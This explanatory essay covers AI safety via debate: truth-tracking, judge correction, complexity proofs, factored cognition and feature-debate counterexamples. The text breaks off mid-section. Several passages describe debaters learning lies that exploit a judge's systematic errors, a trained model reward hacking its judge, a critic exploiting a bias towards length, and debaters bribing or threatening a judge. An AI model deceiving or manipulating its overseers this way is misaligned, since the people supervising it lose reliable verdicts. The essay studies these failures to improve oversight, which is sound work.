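# When AI debate can favour true answers despite an imperfect judge

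## Two claims about debate: that truth wins, and that the judge corrects mistakes

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or an AI model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

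Developers need something like this because of how they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards whatever they rate highly. That works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. For example, a person can judge a robot's backflip without being able to do one. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to spot, and in those cases the ratings reward answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

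*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research in a sealed data centre. In 12 hours it does work that would take humans one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The supervisors want to know whether the agent has faked its results, but redoing the work themselves would defeat the purpose of using it. Debate gives them a second, equally capable system with an incentive to look for faked results.

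The intuition comes from the board game Go. A novice who sees one move by a champion program cannot assess it. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two copies play to the end of the game, the novice can count the score.

The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models through debate on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater.) The model plays both parts, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers ask the judge eight times and average the votes, so if six of the eight go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training makes the moves that earned more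 reward more likely. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer.

### A debate in four turns

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice opens with Alaska. The judge has no objection to Alaska but cannot tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge thinks Bali is obviously right. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge, who had never heard of the service, goes back to Bali. If Alice has no answer, Alice resigns and Bali wins.

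Suppose Bali is the better choice. Then the judge was right after turn two, wrong after turn three and right again after turn four. The judge was partly lucky to be right after turn two, because they hadn't thought about passports. If the debate had ended one turn earlier, Alice would have won the reward with a misleading objection.

### Which answers win

Readers could easily draw two different lessons from this story. The first is about which answers win. A debate protocol is truth-tracking if true answers win when both debaters play well. Irving and colleagues base their hope for truth-tracking debate on a single premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

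Debaters "play well" here when they reach an equilibrium, a term from game theory for a state in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In an honest equilibrium, both debaters are honest and neither would gain by switching to dishonesty. The scoring is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses. (Rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change either debater's incentives.) Zero-sum scoring gives each debater a reason to expose the other's errors. If both could score well by keeping quiet, they might settle on a pair of consistent lies.

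In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player's expected payoff is also the same in every equilibrium. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this property to split a debate into two stages, the opening answers and the argument that follows. For any pair of opening answers, the argument has a definite value to each side under best play, so a good debater can choose an opening answer by how well it would fare in the argument.

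They then define truth-tracking, which they call truth promotion, by how far the winning answer is from the true one. A debate is ε-truth promoting if that distance is at most ε in every equilibrium and every possible state of the world. When ε is zero, only true answers win. A looser version requires only that the distance be small on average across possible worlds. Neither version includes the judge's beliefs during the debate.

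For yes-or-no claims, theorists usually divide the guarantee in two. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim can win. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat the defender of a false claim. A protocol needs both, and either is trivial to get alone. For example, a judge who always sides with the defender gives perfect completeness but no soundness.

How the honest side wins also matters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, so an honest debater who follows the rules does well whatever the opponent tries. They contrast it with an earlier protocol that has a weaker form of soundness, a Stackelberg guarantee, which means that every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. They expect training to work much better when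 honesty is a dominant strategy, which is plausible because the honest debater then doesn't need to work out the opponent's particular strategy.

### What the judge comes to believe

The vacation story also illustrates judge correction, which happens when the judge adopts the correct view after hearing a valid argument or counterargument. Researchers can measure it without training anybody, by asking what the judge believes before and after a debate.

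*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with people reading debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is encouraging about human judges, but the debaters were off-the-shelf copies of one AI model that had not been trained to debate. The result doesn't show what they would have learned to say if their reward had depended on those people's judgments.

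Whether truth wins a debate depends partly on the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. It remains unclear when the judge has to recognise it. The judge might need to be right after every turn, at the final verdict, or only on the one small question that decides the argument. Protocols differ greatly in which of these they require.

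The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a game that is scored after every turn. A debater who makes an apparently decisive counterargument gains one point, and the debater whose argument it defeats loses two. In the essay's example, someone has found $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the finder may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office instead. The judge agrees, so the second AI gains a point and the first loses two. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge now sides with the first AI, which gains a point while the second loses two.

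All those verdicts feed into training, including the wrong ones. The essay allows for some wrong verdicts because it assumes that bad counterarguments have counterarguments too. Still, these verdicts are hard for a judge to give. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can easily say who won a game of Go but have trouble saying which moves were mistakes, even when they can see the whole game.

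If only the final verdict counts, it doesn't matter if the judge is wrong for most of the debate, as long as the judge settles on the right answer by the end. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept this kind of record for debates between people at New York University. Judges gave a probability for each answer in every round and chose when to stop, and the debaters' scores depended only on the last probability. In a third of their mistakes, judges had stopped too soon, either after a single round or straight after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind the final decision.

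Other protocols require even less of the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must split the count, say into 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows the upper half has only 10, so he challenges it. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the part with the surplus, and after a few more rounds Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. The judge's only other task is to check that the parts add up.

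When debaters split a claim into sub-claims, and those into further sub-claims, they form a decomposition tree. The question at the bottom, which the judge answers directly, is a leaf question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the smallest number of bits of the debate transcript that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. It finds that very few bits can suffice, even for complex tasks.

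However, this saving means that the judge accepts every step the debaters didn't dispute without checking it, and that a single mistake on the leaf question makes the wrong debater win. The original proof for debate avoids this problem by assuming that the judge never makes mistakes. Buhl and colleagues instead list good human input as an assumption, separate from their assumptions about the debaters.

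### How the claims come apart

A judge can answer the leaf question correctly without having changed their mind, or change their mind whenever they should and still reach the wrong conclusion. So the two claims can both hold, both fail, or hold one without the other.

| | Truth wins | Truth loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge corrects** | The judge hears about expedited passports, returns to Bali, and Bali wins. | The judge weighs every fact correctly, but proving the true claim takes twenty facts and the debate has room for ten. |
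| **Judge does not correct** | The judge goes on believing that there are 26 primes up to 100, but sees that 91 isn't prime, and the rules give Bob the win. | The judge already believes Alice's false opening statement, and nothing Bob says shifts that belief. |

The case in which the judge reasons well and truth still loses follows a construction by Kovařík and Carey. It shows that better judges alone won't make truth win every debate. The stubborn judge in the last cell comes from Irving and colleagues, who worry about belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The prime-counting case is more hopeful because, if enough real questions resemble it, debate can favour true answers without anyone having to show that judges change their minds well.

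### Ten kinds of lie

The judge's average accuracy can lead to the wrong conclusion, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a dishonest debater can use any of ten kinds of lie on any question. With a certain judge, an honest debater wins 70% of the time against each of nine kinds, but only 40% of the time against the tenth. In a test with an even mix of all ten, the judge is right 67% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40%), and so appears to favour the truth.

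Two equally good honest debaters each win half the time. If one of them switches to any of the nine weak lies, that debater's win rate falls to 30%, but switching to the tenth lie raises it to 60%. So honesty is not an equilibrium, and a debater trained to win will learn the tenth lie. The judge is no worse than before, but is right only 40% of the time when this debater faces an honest one. Further training won't restore honesty, because once both debaters use the tenth lie, each wins half the time, and one who returned to honesty would win only 40%.

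A judge who is right only 55% of the time, but against every kind of lie, would do worse on the test than the 67% judge. Yet no lie would beat an honest opponent more than 45% of the time, so honest debaters would have no reason to start lying. Training with the 67% judge, by contrast, teaches debaters to lie. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* similarly says of its own rough case for honesty that a general argument would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation.

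Something like this happens in real training runs. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model on the judge's verdicts with no opponent, its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had found systematic errors, which are mistakes the judge repeats whenever the same kind of answer comes up. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because it too had found a systematic error: the judge favoured long answers.

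Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They treat the debaters as learners who have to infer the judge's standards from one verdict at a time. For any constant d greater than one, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge is faultless. If the judge's verdicts are wrong in k rounds, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k bad ones, the best methods make roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. Their error rate therefore settles at the rate of bad labels over time, while in debate it may always stay higher.

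Even with a faultless judge, debate may not lead to true answers, because an honest winning strategy can exist that training never finds. Lechner and colleagues describe problems where two debaters cannot learn the right answers by playing against each other, but can learn them after a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate.

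## The original proof, with a judge who is limited but never wrong

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and asked which questions debate could then settle. The program has to be fast, so it can't work out hard answers itself, but unlike a person, it always applies its rules correctly.

Their theorem uses three classes of yes-or-no problems from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems where every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.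 One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. PSPACE includes all of P and NP.

Irving and colleagues compare these classes to ways of training an AI. A judge who answers alone can settle only problems in P. This is like supervised learning, where a model learns to copy answers people already have. If Alice can first offer a proof for the judge to check, the range extends to NP. This is like reinforcement learning from human feedback. Letting Bob reply adds another level, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle everything in PSPACE, while the judge still does only polynomial work.

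### Working back from the last move

Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The judge's program, H, reads q and everything the debaters said, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

Suppose one move is left and it is Bob's. Bob can check what H would output for every statement he could make. If any statement gives 0, he makes it and wins. If none does, Alice wins whatever he says. So every position with one move left has a definite winner.

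Now go back one move, to Alice's turn. Each statement she could make leads to a position whose winner we already know. Alice wins if at least one of those positions is a win for her, and otherwise Bob wins. Repeating this step leads back to the start of the debate. With best play, Alice wins exactly when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where x₀, x₂ and so on are Alice's statements and x₁, x₃ and so on are Bob's.

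So far the argument works for any H, even a program that always picks the politer debater. The choice of H connects winning to truth, and for this Irving and colleagues rely on a textbook theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast program H and a polynomial number of moves such that the formula above is true exactly when the correct answer to q is yes. With that program as judge, Alice wins exactly when the answer she defends is correct.

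Their example of a simulation gives an idea of why a suitable H exists. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so it either finishes within 2^m steps or goes round in a loop forever. Alice states how the run ends and what state the computer is in halfway through. If she is wrong about the ending, at least one half of the run must contain an error. Bob picks that half, Alice states its midpoint, and they continue until a single step remains, which the judge checks. Forty rounds are enough for a run of about a trillion steps. (This works only if each state fully determines the next, so it doesn't cover simulations with random events.)

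Under the theorem, a suitable judge H exists for each problem. Developers who use human judges can't choose H to suit the problem. They can write instructions, but H is then determined by the verdicts the person actually gives, and the proof applies only if those verdicts match the ones the theorem requires. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only", but take them as a sign that the judge's limits need not restrict what debate can achieve.

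### Adding eight numbers

A small invented example, which follows the same pattern as the prime count, shows how the proof works. The judge can add only two numbers and has a list of eight: 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6. The true total is 64, but Alice claims it is 67.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | What the judge checks | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight add up to 67 | The first four make 33, the last four 34 | 33 + 34 = 67 | The last four |
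| The last four add up to 34 | 14 and 3 make 17, 8 and 6 make 17 | 17 + 17 = 34 | The last two |
| The last two add up to 17 | The seventh number is 8, the eighth is 9 | 8 + 9 = 17 | The eighth number |
| The eighth number is 9 | None | The list has 6, so Bob wins | |

Alice could have put the error elsewhere, for instance by claiming that the first four numbers add up to 36, but she can't get rid of it. If a total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong too. If she had claimed 64 and split it honestly, Bob would have reached a number she had read correctly, whichever parts he chose.

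By the third row, every addition has been right, so the judge might well think that Alice is careful and lean towards 67. As with the primes, this does no harm, because the judge never has to give an opinion of the total. Even when Bob wins, the judge doesn't know that the answer is 64.

The transcript alone doesn't prove that 67 is wrong. Alice could have defended the true total and still lost by carelessly splitting 64 into 34 and 30. Her defeat shows only that she made a false claim somewhere. It counts against 67 because a good debater defending the true total would never need to make a false claim.

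The judge did three additions here instead of seven, which isn't much of a saving. But with 1,048,576 numbers, the judge would do 20 additions and look up one number, instead of doing more than a million additions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* quantifies this saving. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can do fundamentally better. For problems that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, the paper gives an exact bound of log s + 3 bits. One way to arrive at these numbers is for Alice to write down the value at every gate and for Bob to name one he says is wrong. Naming a gate takes log s bits, and three more give its two inputs and its output. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge would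 read about 23 bits.

### What has to go right

The judge must answer correctly at whichever leaf the debate reaches, because a dishonest Bob can steer towards the one number in a million that the judge would misread. The judge also needs something to check the leaf against, which in the example is the list. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

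The judge must also check every split correctly. With sums, this only requires adding two numbers. It is harder in ordinary language, because a word can change its meaning between steps. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments at OpenAI in which people played the AI debaters, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2021). The debate was about how the water level changes when icebergs with various things inside them melt. One debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice and an air bubble inside it, and sometimes for the ice alone. A judge who sees only one step at a time can find each step acceptable and miss the contradiction.

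Barnes's team responded with a rule called cross-examination. They would save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and later let the opponent ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. This helps with ambiguity, but the judge still has to be able to tell whether the clarified step is valid.

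Finally, Bob must find the flaw. If he picked halves at random in the example, he would reach the false number one time in eight, and Alice would win with a false total the other seven. With 1,048,576 numbers, he would reach it about once in a million debates. The judge can't choose for him, because both halves look equally plausible until the end. Barnes compares this to hearing two physicists argue about a problem you don't understand, each saying the other has made a mistake. You could only guess which alleged mistake to examine, but the physicists know which one is real, so it makes sense to let them choose.

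Her team also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to look next. An honest debater who has spotted a real mistake regains these points when the mistake is revealed, but a dishonest debater who keeps choosing irrelevant questions to force a draw does not.

Irving and colleagues guarantee good opponents by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes calls this "a totally unreasonable assumption". A real system might detect that a long argument contains an error and still be unable to find it.

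Later theory has made the judge's role more explicit while keeping the judge just as reliable. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that receives a question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge are algorithms that can consult the box, and the aim is to consult it as rarely as possible. Because the box is a fixed function, it always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas real people can change their answers.

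*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), by contrast, allows for human error in a setting where a person checks an AI model's claims directly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs a check incorrectly. Each application has to provide its own values for these two rates, which seems right, since reading a number off a list and assessing a physics argument will have very different error rates.

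### A checkable tree for every correct answer

Sums are easy to split, but most questions don't come with a rule for splitting them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out what debate needs from such questions in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He calls the assumption weak factored cognition. It says that every question with a correct answer has a decomposition tree with these properties:

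- At each leaf, a person can verify that the answer is correct.
- At each split, a person can verify that the answer is correct, assuming that the sub-answers are.
- The person never accepts an incorrect answer when the sub-answers are correct.

Under the strong version of the assumption, a person can also find the tree by breaking questions down and combining the answers. Iterated amplification, a related training method in which people split questions and AI systems answer the parts, needs the strong version. Debate can work with the weak version because the AI debaters, rather than the judge, have to find the tree.

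In Shah's proof, the honest first player follows the tree. At a split, this player states the sub-answers and claims that the main answer follows from them. At a leaf, the player states the answer. The opponent has to concede or dispute one of the sub-answers, and each dispute moves the debate one level down. Since the tree is finite, they eventually reach a leaf. The judge can verify that the honest player's answer there is true, so the honest player wins.

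A player who always wins can't do any better, so the first player has no reason to switch to dishonesty. If both players answer at the same time, the same honest strategy wins at least half the time. That is the most either player can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium there too.

In this proof too, the judge only makes local checks and never has to form a correct view of the original question. But the third property in the list is demanding, because it requires that no split anywhere in the tree looks valid when it isn't.

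Abram Demski, who wrote the essay, doubted that the opponent would have to go down the honest player's tree at all. In his example, the honest player says that 2 + 2 is 4 and gives a simple breakdown. The opponent ignores this and says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest player disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can appeal to 2 + 4 = 7, and then to 2 + 5 = 8. Each step follows from the one below it, but the argument never reaches a leaf. (Anyone can see that 2 + 3 isn't 6, of course. The example stands for claims that a judge can't check at a glance.)

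Shah replied that he prefers rules under which each side must attack the other's argument. If a dishonest player still kept the debate on their own endless tree, developers could explore both players' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. The honest player's tree would then end in a verified leaf.

This seems a good answer as long as the honest tree is short enough. Shah accepts that a debate limited to N levels needs the stronger assumption that every question has a tree at most N levels deep, which he thinks is presumably false. The guarantee doesn't cover questions with deeper trees, because the honest argument can't finish in time either.

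Demski also objected that some true answers have no tree of any size. His example is what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, no argument could establish that now, so an honest debater who said "fish" could not support the answer.

Shah answered that he usually wants debate to produce what people would justifiably believe after a lot of reflection. Here, they would conclude that nobody can know, or perhaps guess based on what ancient Greeks normally ate. This goal is sensible, but it narrows the promise that truth wins. The proof shows an advantage only for truths that a person could verify through a series of checkable steps.

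### Taking unchallenged claims on trust

Now suppose Alice honestly claims that the eight numbers add up to 64, with 33 in the first half and 31 in the second. Bob disputes the second half, then the last two numbers, then the eighth. The judge looks at the list, finds that the eighth number is 6, as Alice said, and declares her the winner.

But the judge never looked at the first four numbers. If they really added up to 40, the transcript would be the same. The judge accepts 33 only because Bob would have disputed it if it were false.

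Demski thinks this requires strange behaviour from a human judge. The judge has to take claims about large computations as true until someone proves otherwise, and so has to assume that at least one debater is honest. That is reasonable if the debaters already play well, but early in training a false claim may go unchallenged because the opponent hasn't learned to look for it. Demski wants judges to be able to give their honest opinion throughout training, instead of having to treat claims as honest when many of them aren't.

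Judges who do give their honest opinion run into a different problem. Early in training, they have little reason to believe that unchallenged claims are true, so they learn almost nothing from a debate about a very large sum. Their verdicts then give the debaters little reason to split claims and look for errors. As long as debaters don't do this, judges are right not to trust them, but training can't teach debaters to do it without that trust.

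Demski's own argument for debate is therefore less ambitious. It covers problems like those in NP, where the judge can assess each claim on its merits. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find a short route through many cities. Finding a good route can be very hard, but the answer is an explicit path, and an opponent can discredit it by pointing out a single error. Demski calls a statement a-honest if no single honest reply would make the judge disbelieve it, and b-honest if it would survive a debate of many steps. Judges who believe that debaters are a-honest can trust the route, but not a claim about the sum of a million numbers, because exposing an error in the sum may take 20 steps.

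Barnes replied that debate can't achieve much without trust. If an answer's full explanation is exponentially large and the judge accepts only what they have checked, confirming the answer would take exponentially many debates. Demski pointed out that Barnes had said elsewhere that judges shouldn't trust claims by default. She saw no contradiction, given the assumption that one of the debaters is honest. If the debaters give different answers, the judge doesn't know which to trust. But the judge can trust an answer that one debater gives and the other doesn't challenge, because the honest debater has let it stand.

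In the sum example, neither debater disputes 33, so the judge uses it without checking. They disagree about the eighth number, so the judge looks at the list.

Barnes's rule specifies which claims to trust, but it doesn't fully answer Demski, who worries about when that trust becomes justified. She also argued that if only a few claims were dishonest, they would have honest refutations, and training would soon discourage them. That is plausible once most claims are honest, but Demski is asking how training gets to that point. In the interview, Barnes herself said that a winning transcript is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was "actually playing reasonably".

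For structured problems, part of the difficulty goes away if the rules determine the winner and the judge reports only the results of the checks. The judge in the sum game can say that the additions are right and that the eighth number is 6 without claiming to believe anything about the first four. This also gives Alice some reason to be honest from the beginning. Against a Bob who picks halves at random, an honest Alice never loses, while an Alice with one false number loses one debate in eight. But with a million numbers, the dishonest Alice would lose only about one debate in a million, and the difference would hardly affect training.

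It would therefore help to begin with small problems, and Demski suggests a version of this. Developers would first train debaters on claims that an unaided judge can assess, until they were confident that the debaters were a-honest. They would then freeze those debaters, let the judge consult them while the next generation trained on harder claims, and repeat. In the sum game, a judge with reliable help on pairs of numbers could assess claims about four numbers, then eight, and so on.

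Barnes objected that a judge who consults smaller debates is still trusting claims lower in the tree. Demski agreed that this would bring back similar problems if developers let the judge do it before the debaters were a-honest. In his plan, the judge would rely on answers to small questions only after the debaters had learned to answer them honestly. He doesn't claim to have a training procedure that achieves even the first stage, and he expects debaters might become temporarily less honest each time the judge gains new abilities.

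## Why a judge who updates correctly can still be misled

In the original proof, the judge checks small steps and never has to weigh up a whole argument. Kovařík and Carey instead study a judge who weighs arguments perfectly, and they find that false answers still win some debates. In their simple model, the debaters reveal only true facts, and the judge updates on each fact by the rules of probability.

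### Debating with facts alone

In the model called feature debate, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Many are yes-or-no facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A question asks for the value of some function f of these features, and that value also lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the world is a picture, the features could be its pixels and the question could be how likely the picture is to show a cat.

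Both debaters see the whole world. They name their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time, and a random draw decides who argues first. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, without repeats, until each has revealed N features. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the model because the judge can look up one feature per debate. If a debater lied about a feature, the opponent would point this out, the judge would check, and the liar would lose.

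The judge knows how likely every possible world is. After the last statement, the judge's estimate f̂ is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probabilities. The first debater scores

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second scores the negative of this. Debaters therefore want to name an answer close to where the judge will end up. The answer with the higher score becomes the outcome, and the error is its distance from the true value of f.

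The judge updates correctly on the content of each revealed feature. Its one flaw is that it doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal that feature.

### A lamp with ten switches

An invented example, based on one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, shows how a judge who updates correctly can be misled. Ten switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of them are up. All ten are up, so the lamp is off. The judge can't see the switches or the lamp, but knows that each switch had a 1% chance of being up. Alice argues that the lamp is on, Bob argues that it is off, and each makes three statements. The percentages are the judge's probability that the lamp is on.

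| Statement | If Alice speaks first | If Bob speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | Alice reveals a switch that is up: 91.7% | Bob mentions the colour of the lamp: 9.1% |
| 2 | Bob reveals a second: 7.5% | Alice reveals a switch that is up: 91.7% |
| 3 | Alice reveals a third: 93.4% | Bob reveals a second: 7.5% |
| 4 | Bob reveals a fourth: 5.7% | Alice reveals a third: 93.4% |
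| 5 | Alice reveals a fifth: 95.2% | Bob reveals a fourth: 5.7% |
| 6 | Bob reveals a sixth: 3.9% | Alice reveals a fifth: 95.2% |

Every number in the table is correct given the facts revealed so far. After the first switch, for example, the lamp is on unless an odd number of the other nine are up, and the chance of that is only about 8%. Each time, the judge expects no more surprises but gets another one, so whoever speaks last wins. Bob could try other statements when he goes first, but Alice's last statement would always leave the judge more than 90% sure that the lamp is on.

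Kovařík and Carey prove that the best opening answers in any feature debate lie between the judge's final estimate when the debater who wants a high number goes first and the final estimate when that debater goes second. Every answer in this range is equally good, and every answer outside it does worse. For the lamp, the range runs from below 10% to above 90%. The true answer, zero, is outside the range, so a debater who gives it does slightly worse on average than one who says "90%".

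Based on this result, they suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers greatly changes the scores, the debate is probably far from truth-tracking.

### How many statements are enough

If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer always wins, because either debater can reveal all of those features without the other's help. In the lamp example, ten statements per debater would settle the question.

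The guarantee fails if there is even one relevant feature too many. Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then be as large as 1 in the worst world and can average ½ across all worlds. To see how the average can reach ½, suppose each of the ten switches is equally likely to be up or down, and each debater can make nine statements. One debater reveals nine switches and the other makes only irrelevant statements. The tenth switch is as likely as not to reverse the answer, so the judge's confidence is still 50%, as it was before the debate.

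Debate does much better when some features matter more than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each statement reveals one binary digit of one feature. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on, halving each time. After each debater has made N statements, the error is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. If L is 1, nine statements each bring the error down to 1/8 or less, and 100 statements each bring it below 1/1,000. The judge gets close to the truth long before learning every feature, but with real questions we can rarely be sure that each further fact matters half as much as the last.

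A more familiar case is a list of pros and cons, where each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so each debater does best by revealing the strongest facts on their side, and it no longer matters who speaks first.

Even a judge who updates correctly can be badly wrong after a short debate, because a short debate favours a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones. Suppose that the odds of a claim start out even, that twelve facts each double them, and that three facts each divide them by eight. All the evidence together makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour, or 89%. If each side makes only three statements, one side multiplies the odds by 8 and the other divides them by 512. The odds end up at 1 to 64, so the judge gives the claim a probability of 1.5%. The judge reaches 50% with nine statements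 per side and 89% with twelve.

Kovařík and Carey find a way to shorten such debates. If debaters present their strongest facts first, each debater's facts can only stay as strong or get weaker. The judge can therefore stop once the losing debater couldn't catch up even if all their remaining facts were as strong as their last one. This predicts how the full debate would have ended, but that result may differ from what all the evidence supports.

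### Claims that are harder to defend than to attack

Sometimes the true side has more to prove. Suppose a rocket is safe only if all twenty of its valves are sound, and each valve independently has a 90% chance of being sound. All twenty are in fact sound, but the judge doesn't know this and starts with a 12% estimate that the rocket is safe. Alice, who argues that it is safe, has ten statements and uses them to reveal ten sound valves, which raises the judge's estimate to 35%. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, uses his to describe the launch site. The judge has weighed everything correctly and still thinks that the rocket is probably unsafe.

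A large last-speaker advantage is a reason to distrust a debate, but there is none in this case. The judge finishes at 35%, far from the truth, whichever debater speaks first. The lack of such an advantage is therefore no reason to trust a debate.

A dishonest debater can also use up the opponent's turns. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, a rare problem would by itself make the true answer false, but an equally rare fix cancels it. At first the judge ignores both. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero because the fix is so unlikely. The honest debater must then spend a turn revealing the fix. The passport and the expedited service in the vacation debate had the same structure. The honest debater needs even more turns if explaining a problem away takes several facts. If it takes five and each side has ten statements, two objections use up all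 of the honest debater's turns and a third wins.

### A judge with the wrong starting beliefs

It is fair to object that ten raised switches are extremely unlikely if each has a 1% chance of being raised. A judge would almost never meet such a world, and should be surprised repeatedly in one. Debate can't reasonably be expected to work in every world this unlikely.

But the same thing happens in ordinary worlds if the judge's starting beliefs are wrong. Suppose each switch is up about half the time, but the judge still believes it is up only 1% of the time. In a typical case, five of the ten switches are up and the lamp is on. If Bob speaks last, he can leave the judge more than 90% sure that it is off. The judge still updates correctly on each fact, but does so from the wrong starting beliefs.

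Kovařík and Carey propose to model a biased judge as one who updates correctly from the wrong starting probabilities, but they don't prove any results about biased judges. They note that failures which are rare with an unbiased judge might become the norm with a biased one. They would also like to know how far a judge can depart from the ideal before the wrong side starts to win. Some failures don't fit the model. For instance, a debater might bribe or threaten the judge, and wouldn't need to be able to carry out the threat as long as the judge believed it.

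Imperfect debaters are also a problem. A stronger debater may win from the weaker position, and a losing debater may complicate the argument in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake. Both happen when people play Go. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying this by giving two copies of one debating program different amounts of computing time. They leave open which real debates resemble their favourable cases and which resemble their counterexamples, which is the most important question for anyone who wants to use the results.

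### What the debaters can't do in this model

The main reply to Kovařík and Carey is that debaters in their model, feature debate, can only reveal facts. In ordinary debate, a debater can make a large claim, and the opponent can challenge any part of it. A judge who uses only the facts revealed in a debate of polynomial length can consider only a polynomial amount of information. According to this reply, feature debate can therefore settle only problems in P, whereas the original proof showed that debate could settle any problem in PSPACE.

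Challenges easily handle most of the examples. In the rocket debate, Alice asks Bob which valve is faulty. He has to name one, the judge inspects it, and Bob loses. The lamp example works like the sum of eight numbers. Alice, who says the lamp is on, must say whether an odd or even number of switches are up in each half. After at most four splits, she and Bob disagree about a single switch, and the judge looks at it. The judge's belief about how often switches are up never matters, so a bias in that belief can't affect the result. To counter stalling, the honest debater can ask which problem has no fix and then refute only the one named.

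The pros and cons also become manageable, because a debater can claim that the evidence contains twelve doublings and three divisions by eight, and the judge has to check only the parts the opponent disputes. But this requires the judge to accept unchallenged claims, with all the difficulties Demski raised.

Some of the counterexamples survive:

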